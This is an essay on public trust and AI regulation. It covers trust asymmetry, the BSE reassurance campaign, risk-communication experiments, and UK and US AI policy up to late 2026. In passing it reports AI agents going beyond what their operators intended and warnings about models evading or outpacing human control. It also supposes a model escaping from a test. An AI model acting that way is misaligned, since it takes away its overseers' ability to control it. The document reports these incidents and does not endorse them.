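If belief that the source is reliable starts at 80 per cent, one failed assurance cuts it to 29 per cent, while one that holds up raises it only to 88 per cent, because even an unreliable source's assurances hold up half the time. After the failure, four assurances in a row would have to hold up to bring belief back above 80 per cent.

Now suppose the source had announced a 20 per cent risk of failure. Its products fail at that rate if it is reliable, and still fail half the time if it is not.

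| What the source announced | Belief in it after a failure | Belief in it after a success |
|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | 29% | 88% |
| There is a 20% risk | 62% | 86% |

The warning costs the source two points of trust if all goes well and saves it 33 if the product fails.

Trust need not decline over time with these figures, because in the first case a failure happens only 14 per cent of the time, and on average the frequent small gains exactly balance the rare large loss. The calculation also leaves out sources that exaggerate risk. In it, a source can be unreliable only by being too optimistic, so it could announce a 20 per cent risk every week and lose no trust when no disaster followed. People would soon ignore a real government that did this.

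### What people already believe

Later researchers found that Slovic's result depends partly on his choice of nuclear power, which many people already disliked. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which participants read about twelve invented events, half good and half bad, set in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, while good news had the larger effect on trust in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably.

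In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found something similar. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, but people in the middle still gave more weight to bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also found, in two surveys about nuclear power and food, that people's initial trust affected how they responded to the news.

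Undecided people probably matter most for trust in AI. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll, 54 per cent of UK adults said they knew only a little about AI. Many of them are presumably undecided, though some may hold firm views. If they resemble the undecided people in the food survey, a well-publicised AI failure will affect them more than a success of the same size.

Real disasters can change opinion less than one would expect. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power rose only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. This is better evidence than most because it compares the same people's answers before and after a real event. But the reactor was in the Soviet Union, and people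 might have judged a British official more harshly if the local plant had exploded just after the official had promised it was safe.

Eiser and White also compared news of single events with news of lasting policies. In a small experiment with 36 participants, good policies raised trust in a nuclear plant's managers by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to +3, about twice as much as good events did (0.83). People can infer from a policy how managers will behave on many future occasions, whereas an event may be a fluke. By the same reasoning, a rule that every powerful AI model must pass a safety test before release should build more trust than a press release about one model that passed.

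### Shared values

People judge officials on more than their record. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who seem to share their values, and that this trust makes a technology's benefits look larger and its risks smaller. Answers from students in Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener fitted this well. They would also fit the reverse order, in which students who liked nuclear power inferred that the people running it shared their values.

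*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003) separates trust, which rests on similar values, from confidence, which rests on performance. Confidence is close to what Onora O'Neill calls reliability. The Tony Blair Institute makes a similar distinction when it asks for both good intentions and systems that work. A government can improve confidence by publishing test results, but people who think the government sides with technology companies may read the same results as advertising.

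This is awkward for ministers, who are usually frank about why they want trust. The white paper says that trust will speed adoption, attract investment and help keep the UK a global leader in AI. A parent who mainly wants her child's school to be careful with AI may conclude that the government has other priorities. Nobody has shown that such explanations reduce trust, but they will not reassure the majority of people in surveys who already worry that the government will put the technology sector first.

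### How a risk grows or shrinks in the telling

Most people hear about a danger from somebody else. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) set out a theory of this process. An accident or a scientific finding reaches the public through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom selects some details and adds an interpretation. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales or new laws, which may spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. The theory was meant to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm, but it also covers cases where institutions play down a serious risk and the public hardly notices it.

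The word "amplification" suggests that there is a correct estimate of a risk, presumably the experts', and that the media exaggerate it. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* objects that nobody has made clear what gets amplified, the coverage or the risk itself. This objection is especially strong for AI, because experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. A frightening headline might exaggerate the danger by one researcher's estimate and understate it by another's.

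Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, also question the theory's assumption about how much trust there ought to be, and the practice of treating any loss of public trust as damage. The framework is still a useful reminder that ministers only start the process of communicating a risk. A careful official statement about loss of control of AI may reach most people as a headline about killer robots, or not reach them at all.

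### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

Britain's experience with BSE, or "mad cow disease", is the best-known warning against official reassurance. Vets identified this fatal brain disease in British cattle in 1986. For the next ten years ministers told people that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). The Independent names Stephen Churchill, who died in May 1995 aged 19, as the first victim. vCJD has killed nearly 180 people in the UK.

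The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, concluded that the public felt betrayed after the announcement, and that "confidence in government pronouncements about risk was a further casualty". In passages that Hansard (2000) reproduces, Phillips found that ministers sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote, and that their preoccupation with preventing an alarmist overreaction had led them into a mistaken campaign of reassurance.

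The claim that beef was safe depended on slaughterhouses removing the parts most likely to carry the infection. Phillips criticised the government for repeatedly reassuring people without always telling them this, and wrote that the object of its presentation was "sedation". The omission probably also made the safety measures less effective, because a slaughterhouse worker who has heard that BSE cannot harm people has less reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord. According to Hansard (2001), the inquiry found significant failures to enforce the measures. In the same Commons debate, an MP said that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a link with human health, and had not told the public.

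The Independent reports that Phillips criticised a decision to cover up the disease for the first six months after its discovery. He found no concealment after that, but anyone who learned of the early cover-up would have had reason to wonder whether it had continued over the following nine years.

Ministers would have lost some trust in 1996 whatever they had said earlier, because people had been eating the beef. They might have lost much less if they had said from the start that transmission was unlikely but possible, and explained what they were doing to prevent it. This is the difference between 29 and 62 per cent in the table, though we can't test whether it would have applied in the 1990s. Phillips's account of how the public felt is also a judge's interpretation of events rather than a measurement of trust before and after.

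### The House of Lords changes the advice

Earlier in 2000, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee had published *Science and Society*. Down To Earth's *Demystifying science* quotes its first paragraph, which says that BSE had "rocked" public confidence in scientific advice to the government. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, explained its origins at a meeting that the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) summarised. Besides BSE, he mentioned the row over genetically modified crops and Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell had planned to sink in the Atlantic until protests stopped it. He found it paradoxical that the public was fascinated by science but did not trust scientists.

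British officials and scientists had long assumed that people who distrusted science did not understand it and needed it explained better. According to POST's *Science and Society* (2003), written by Parliament's science advisers, the committee instead recommended making openness and dialogue with the public an integral part of scientific decision-making. In Hansard (2001), Jenkin told the Lords that few committee reports could have met with such enthusiasm, including from the government. Within a few years the government was funding public dialogues on new technologies through a programme called Sciencewise.

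The committee may have been wrong about whom people distrusted. In Eiser and White's two postal surveys a few years later, about mobile phones and contaminated land, scientists were among the most trusted sources, and business and national government were among the least trusted. Phillips likewise wrote that people had lost confidence in the government's statements, not in science as such. If the problem was distrust of ministers, better communication by scientists could not have solved it.

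Two decades later, experts told Research Professional News (*Twenty years after influential Lords report*) that institutions were still ignoring the committee's recommendations. The Bletchley summit gives some support to this claim, because participants there treated clearer information as the way to build trust, which is close to the view the committee had tried to replace.

### Admitting mistakes

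In their own experiments, Eiser and White tested whether all official mistakes reduce trust equally. An official assessing a possible danger can correctly warn of it, correctly say that all is well, raise a false alarm, or miss a real danger. In each case, the official can be open with the public about what happened or keep it quiet. The researchers wrote an example of each of the eight combinations, set in a nuclear plant, and asked 64 participants how each would change their trust in the managers on a scale from −3 to +3.

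Whether managers were right about the danger made no significant difference to trust overall. Averaged over the other conditions, trust rose by 0.22 points when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. It rose by 0.37 when they had been cautious, whether or not the danger was real. When they had treated the situation as safe, the paper reports a fall of 1.96, but this is probably a misprint, because the other averages imply a fall of about 0.95.

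Openly admitting a false alarm raised trust more than openly reporting a correct warning. Trust fell by far the most when managers missed a danger and then covered it up. It fell much less when managers ignored a corroded tank that later leaked poison into the environment, but admitted their mistake in a press statement. Eiser and White found similar patterns with vaccines, computer viruses and new medicines. In a further study, one doctor's error slightly lowered trust in doctors generally, so a careless AI company may damage the reputation of careful ones.

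These results are preliminary, and each participant judged only single, imaginary events. The researchers acknowledge that repeated false alarms could reduce trust, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. An actual false alarm about AI was received worse than the imaginary ones. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had been cautious and fairly open, but many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. A company's warning about its product's power also advertises the product, so a company probably gets less credit for a false alarm than a regulator would.

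### Stating uncertainty and drawbacks

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that telling people a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in it and its source. This is relevant to officials, who often fear that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact about a subject such as immigration or global warming, with the figure given alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

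These experiments suggest that officials lose little trust by giving a range, but they tested only the narrow ranges of ordinary statistics. "Between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent" sounds careful, whereas "between almost zero and more than 50 per cent", a fair summary of what AI researchers think about the chance of catastrophe, may sound as if nobody knows anything. Explaining why experts disagree would probably help, since people can't tell an honest disagreement from incompetence by the numbers alone.

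Admitting drawbacks is harder than admitting uncertainty because it gives people a reason not to use the product. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine or specific information about its good or bad features. People who read about bad features were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. The vague message did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more attractive.

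This experiment bears on the disagreement between Parmar and the white paper. Trust in the official source rose while willingness to rely on the product fell, two things that ministers tend to treat as one when they speak of "public trust". A government that describes AI's faults may therefore gain trust for itself and lose some users for AI. A minister whose target is adoption would count that as a failure, but it is the right outcome when an AI system has serious faults.

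Vaccines also differ from AI in ways that could change the result. Health authorities recommend vaccines after large trials and can say how common a side effect is, but governments have no comparable trials to estimate how often a frontier model will help someone build a weapon. People can decide whether to accept a vaccine, but not whether their bank or council uses AI.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

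Several experts who reacted to the Bletchley Declaration worried that official warnings could also distract from existing harms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told the Science Media Centre that attention to frontier risks must not detract from work on concrete harms, such as biased or opaque systems already in use. Elena Simperl of King's College London disliked the continued emphasis on frontier models for a similar reason. The signatories of the open letter to Rishi Sunak had made much the same complaint.

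In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about the harm AI does now. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

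This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, at least just after reading a headline. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and parliamentary time. A minister with one slot for an AI bill may have to choose between addressing bias and addressing loss of control, even if every voter cares about both. Years of coverage might also affect people differently from a few headlines. But the result removes one excuse for official silence, because a government can warn about extreme risks without making the public forget the others.

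### What governments have said since 2023

In a speech on 26 October 2023, ahead of the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that this was nothing to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, his main argument was that the country had to address AI's risks in order to seize its benefits. Judging by the experiments, this was quite a good way to communicate the risk, because he named the danger, said how unlikely he thought it was and admitted that experts disagreed. His advice not to lose sleep was less justified, because how much people should worry depends on how much risk they are willing to accept.

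*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Sunak government's February 2024 reply to its white paper consultation, called the UK government's approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The emphasis changed under Labour. In January 2025 Keir Starmer launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the Tony Blair Institute describes as a bold vision for making the UK a global leader in AI. A month later the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its remit. The change was sharper in the United States. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

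By January 2026 some members of the House of Lords wanted the British government to say much more about the dangers of AI. Hansard (2026) records a debate held after the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, warned about AI systems that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax, who had help with his speech from the campaign group ControlAI, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, threatens humanity with extinction. Lord Goldsmith made a similar request. Baroness Bennett was more sceptical and thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI.

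Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030, that nobody could be sure how the technology would develop, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. He did not mention extinction. He told the peers, "Trust is what turns safety into growth". Three weeks later, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Lloyd said that public trust was vital to AI adoption.

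Leong was at least candid about the uncertainty and did not promise that AI was safe. Fairfax wanted a definite statement, but a government that is unsure should not make one merely to sound serious. Still, "we cannot be sure" can mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance, and people would learn more from a rough estimate with reasons. The argument from trust is weaker for extinction than for smaller disasters, because nobody would be left to feel misled. It applies fully to something like a cyber attack on a hospital, after which many people would ask what ministers had known.

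By the end of November, Andy Burnham was telling a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control. Between 2023 and 2026, the British government's public emphasis moved from danger to growth and back towards danger, but its reason for wanting trust barely changed. Donelan, Leong and Lloyd all presented trust as necessary for AI to spread.

A government can change its position and still be reliable. Models improved greatly over those years, and ministers who said the same thing throughout would have been ignoring the evidence. But most people cannot tell whether a change in tone reflects new test results or a change of prime minister. Officials could help by saying what they used to think, what they think now and which findings changed their minds. In the BSE case, ministers had said for years that beef was safe, so when the evidence changed they had no earlier statements of doubt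 to point to.

Nobody can yet say how much any of these statements changed public trust in AI. British surveys show that concern grew between 2022 and 2024, but that period included the spread of ChatGPT, a change of government and many stories about deepfakes, as well as Sunak's speech and the summit. The Tony Blair Institute's poll, taken four months after Starmer's plan, found people nearly twice as likely to see AI as an economic risk as an opportunity. The plan may have failed to persuade them, or they may have been even more pessimistic before it. To measure an announcement's effect, a pollster would have to question the same people shortly before and after it, and ask whether they had heard of it, since many probably never do.

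## Whether engagement raises trust and trust changes policy

Advocates of public engagement usually assume that it makes people trust the government more, and that governments then act on what people think. Nearly all the evidence for the first assumption comes from subjects other than AI. The second has not held so far in the UK, where most people want AI regulated but Parliament has passed no law on frontier AI.

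### Trust among people who did not take part

A mini-public can raise trust widely only if people outside it hear about it and think better of the government as a result. Belgium's AI panel had 60 members in a country of nearly 12 million. Even if all of them had come to trust the government completely, no national survey would have detected the change.

The political scientists Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested how consulting citizens affects political support in an experiment with about 3,100 Belgians, published in 2023. The experiment was not about AI. Some participants read about a decision that politicians had made alone, and others read about one on which a mini-public, a group of citizens, had advised. Compared with participants who read that politicians had decided alone, people tended to express more political support when the government adopted the mini-public's recommendations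 and less when it did not.

This has an awkward implication for ministers. Suppose that following a panel's advice raises trust by G, ignoring it lowers trust by L, and the chance that the government will follow it is p. On average, the panel raises trust only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If following the public's advice raises trust as much as ignoring it lowers trust, the government has to follow the advice more than half the time for trust to rise overall. If the loss is twice the gain, it has to follow the advice more than two-thirds of the time. A minister could follow the advice more often by asking only questions whose likely answers suit her, but that is roughly what Petit and Oleart mean by citizenwashing.

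Real engagement exercises are harder to study than hypothetical ones because most people never hear of them. Oregon is a partial exception. Since 2010, panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters have studied some of the state's ballot measures, and the state has sent voters the panels' findings in an official pamphlet. Surveys by Katherine Knobloch and colleagues found that voters who knew of the panels or used their findings felt somewhat more able to understand and influence politics. This feeling differs from trust, since a person can feel able to influence a government she thinks is dishonest. People who read official pamphlets closely may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

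Engagement can also make people trust a technology less. In 2003 the British government paid for GM Nation?, a national debate on genetically modified crops with hundreds of local meetings. Most people who attended were hostile to the crops. The organisers also recruited small groups of people who had not volunteered, and these people on the whole became more doubtful as they learned more. The government still approved one variety of modified maize in 2004, with conditions, and its maker soon withdrew it. If the doubts were sound, the debate helped people to place their trust well, as O'Neill would want, though a minister hoping for reassurance would call it a failure.

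President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members gave his government's treatment of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Some of their anger may have been about the policies rather than the broken promise. In Swedish research published in 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether it went their way than on how officials had reached it. A good procedure will therefore do little to satisfy an illustrator who loses the argument over copyright.

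There is little evidence on AI itself. In Belgium, trust in the government hardly changed even among the panel's own members. Nesta has studied AI in social care with Beam, which sells the tool and benefits if people find it acceptable, so someone without that interest should repeat the study before councils rely on it. Even then, a council could infer little from participants' greater comfort about families who had not taken part. Nobody seems to have checked whether the People's Panel on AI or Anthropic's public constitution changed the trust of people who only read about it.

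### How opinion reaches policy

Voters can remove a government only every few years, and they have to judge all its policies at once. Between elections, public opinion can reach ministers in several other ways.

One way public attitudes could affect policy is through legislators who cite polls. According to Hansard (2026), 18 people spoke when the House of Lords debated the case for an AI bill on 4 June 2026. Two cited research on public attitudes by the Ada Lovelace Institute. One was Lord Holmes, who had used the same quotation in February in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). At least seven speakers invoked scientists, AI companies, the head of MI5 or religious leaders such as the Pope. Peers who already wanted a law seem to have used polls as a supporting argument, and nobody said a poll had changed their mind.

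People can also refuse to use a product. In 2014 NHS England postponed care.data, a plan to pool patients' medical records, and by the time it abandoned the plan in 2016, more than a million people had opted out. Ministers are vulnerable to this kind of pressure over AI because they want people to use it. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) describes the government's objective as making the UK the fastest adopter in the G7. But refusal works poorly against frontier risks, because someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose her benefit payments to a cyber attack that used one.

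Protest sometimes changes policy within days. In August 2020 England's exams regulator used a statistical model to set grades for pupils who could not sit exams because of the pandemic. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of teachers' assessments, pupils marched, and the government dropped it four days after the results came out. The pupils knew exactly what they had lost, and the government could easily fix it by restoring the teachers' grades. When the risk comes from a model that nobody has built yet, people usually don't know exactly what they could lose, and the government usually has no easy fix.

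Courts can change policy without majority support. Also in August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. Most people in Britain see benefits in police use of facial recognition, so Bridges probably could not have won a referendum on it.

An official inquiry is slower, but it can help prepare for a law. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, told the June debate that AI needs something like the Warnock committee, which reported on human embryology in 1984. Parliament legislated in 1990. The committee's rule that scientists may not grow an embryo beyond 14 days lasted for decades, partly because so many people had argued about it first. Six years is a very long time in AI, but Harding was comparing an inquiry with a government she thought was "doing nothing", not with a quick law.

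### Britain's missing AI bill

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month was weaker, saying only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers intended to consult first. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness reported a rumour that the consultation had slipped into the new year. The witness also expected the bill to be too narrow to do much about systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had said it was about "tomorrow's models, not today's". In early 2025, newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration.

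In June 2026 Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, was still asking when the consultation would start. The King's Speech in May had included a "regulating for growth" bill to let businesses test new products in controlled conditions, or sandboxes, but no AI regulation bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the 2024 promise "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports that the AI minister would now attend Cabinet, although Burnham later admitted that he had needed persuading. Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had intended, including one at the AI Security Institute, but announced no frontier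 AI bill.

The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Burnham to support the bill. The government refused. A week after the update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights separately called for legislation. The committee had earlier heard evidence that at least 13 regulators deal with AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The regulators also told the committee that they needed money and closer cooperation as well as legal powers.

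Ministers then softened their language without promising anything. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying nobody should assume existing rules "will always be sufficient". On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

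### The government's reasons

Baroness Lloyd gave the fullest defence of the policy in the June debate. She said AI has so many uses that most systems are best regulated at the point of use, by bodies that already understand medicine, finance or law. Laws on data protection and online safety already cover some of what AI does, and the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for safe AI innovation. Several Conservatives partly agreed. Lord Markham thought no single regulator could cover fields as different as health and defence, and Lord Young feared that more rules would favour big companies with compliance departments over start-ups.

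Lloyd's argument works well for a hospital's scan-reading software, whose dangers depend on how doctors use it, but poorly for a model that escapes from a test before anyone has bought it, because there is no point of use yet. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, similarly objected that the serious risks of recent models originate in their development. Lloyd allowed for exceptions by saying "most" systems, but her argument fits the companies covered by Labour's promise least well.

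She also didn't explain why the government had changed its mind. When Lord Harper asked her directly, she repeated that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators know their sectors, both of which were already true when Labour made the promise in 2024.

Other reasons probably mattered more. Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research which found that companies released 7 per cent of models later in the UK than in the United States, or withheld them from the UK altogether. The figure for the EU was 11 per cent. A minister could reasonably fear that a new law would cause more delays. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so the research does not show how much difference one would make.

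At Labour's conference Narayan gave a stranger reason. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. A copyright rule for training in Britain would also not cover a dangerous model trained in California and used by British companies.

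### What moved ministers in the autumn

In October the government began to acquire some powers over AI through an amendment to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and says that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Accounts of its reach differ. Smith, who opposes it, says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a clause that lets the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and thinks it is far too weak. His company monitors AI agents, so he stands to gain from stricter rules. He also reports that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example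 of what the clause would cover.

The pressure grew on 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). In it, MPs argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that the recent incidents had damaged that trust. They listed ten gaps in the law, including the lack of any power to halt a release. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that they wanted the bill in the next session, and a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause risky training. The committee thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts, informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. Like the signatories at Bletchley, it did not include the public among those informing the decision.

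Then someone attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions. On 29 November the AI Security Institute sent Burnham its warning that AI could outpace human control, and he read parts of it to MPs the next day. He had ordered an investigation of the attack, which he believed AI tools had enabled. He also said officials had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to Society for Computers & Law, MPs had asked for a domestic law as well, but 10 Downing Street mentions only the cyber bill and another £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered defences and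 protecting public bodies.

The timing suggests that public opinion was not the main cause. Majorities had told pollsters for years that they wanted AI regulated, but little had happened. An attack and a letter from experts then changed the Prime Minister's priorities within a week. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it had taken both to get Burnham "truly exercised".

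But an attack can influence a government through public opinion. Andrew McDonald of Politico, in the same round-up, wrote that Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue", which implies that it wanted others to see it acting. If the prime minister had not expected blame for the next attack, he might have sent the letter to a junior official. Polling the same people before and after the attack could show whether concern rose, but only records of what ministers said to each other could show whether they were worried about the public or the hackers.

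### American states that did legislate

Some American states have passed rules of a kind that Britain has not. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois addressed a narrower danger in August 2025 by banning the use of AI to provide therapy.

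California is the most instructive case because Newsom vetoed a stronger bill a year before signing a weaker one. Both the bill and the companies' attitude to it had changed. The first version would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and made it easier to hold them liable for disasters. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and the second bill, which drew on their report, relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it. Polls do not explain the different outcomes. Supporters and opponents of the first bill each published surveys that favoured their side, and there is no sign that Californians swung from opposing regulation to supporting it in those twelve months.

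So public support may have been necessary for the law, since a governor would probably not have signed an unpopular bill that many technology companies also disliked, but it did not determine what the law required. In New York, too, Hochul obtained changes after industry lobbying, and these brought the text closer to California's. In Illinois, the social workers' professional association supported the ban on AI therapy, and there had been alarming news stories about chatbots and vulnerable users. The profession's support and a harm that people could easily picture may have helped the ban pass more than any poll did.

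Public opinion may matter more in blocking policies than in creating them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Large technology companies had wanted the proposal. However, Republican governors had opposed it along with Democrats, and the governors were defending their own powers as well as their voters' views.

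It is also hard to tell why companies support regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in frontier development and a limited exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" and warned that this could look like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that by November Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, including audits and risk assessments that sounded compulsory. A company may support a law because the law is good, because it will burden competitors more, or because the alternative is worse, and legislators can use that support without knowing the reason.

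At the federal level, the result was a voluntary accord. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model at the end of September, and Fladgate says this prompted President Trump and the Speaker of the House to call the heads of AI companies to a White House meeting. Six technology companies signed the accord there. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Most Americans, including Republican voters, want more regulation of AI, but the President had said that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

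### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

When Americans voted five weeks later, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet in a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

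CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. This seems to contradict Cygnal, but the difference is mostly in the questions. Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten also named government corruption and the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

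The local results are impressive but do not represent the whole country. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some banned data centres while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato generally opposes regulation, but the point is fair. Many of the measures began with residents' petitions, so they were more likely to appear where opposition was already strong. The measures also concerned data centres, not the safety of AI models.

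The exit poll connects the two subjects to some extent. Most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and they opposed a data centre in their community. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's webinar that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

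Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, both Democrats, made data centres central to their campaigns and won. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so these wins don't show that the issue decided either race.

### Views that do not decide votes

The strongest alternative to the idea that trust and opinion drive AI policy is that most voters have views on AI but do not vote on them. A party can then ignore even a widely held view without losing votes. In the exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, and most of them still voted Republican.

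Suppose that 1 per cent of voters decide on AI alone, and 70 per cent of those want stricter rules. A candidate who promises such rules gains 0.7 points and loses 0.3, and the net gain of 0.4 points would matter only in a very close race. But voters on a local ballot measure about data centres do not have to weigh the issue against inflation or a preferred party, so the same opinion decides the result. The side with majority support could therefore win 40 of 41 such contests, even if only 1 per cent of voters choose candidates on the issue.

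Research on other subjects fits this explanation. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips reported in 2012 that policy in the American states matched the majority's view only about half the time across 39 issues. It matched more often on issues that the public noticed. In a 2014 study of 1,779 national policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent influence after accounting for those of wealthy people and organised interests. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get the policies they want even if policymakers aren't responding to them in particular.

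The technology industry's political spending is evidence on both sides. A political fund backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million and made Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, its first target. Its backers would probably not spend that much if they thought the issue was harmless to them. But some of the fund's advertisements attacked Bores's former job at the data company Palantir rather than his AI bill, which suggests that its strategists did not expect voters to punish him for regulating AI.

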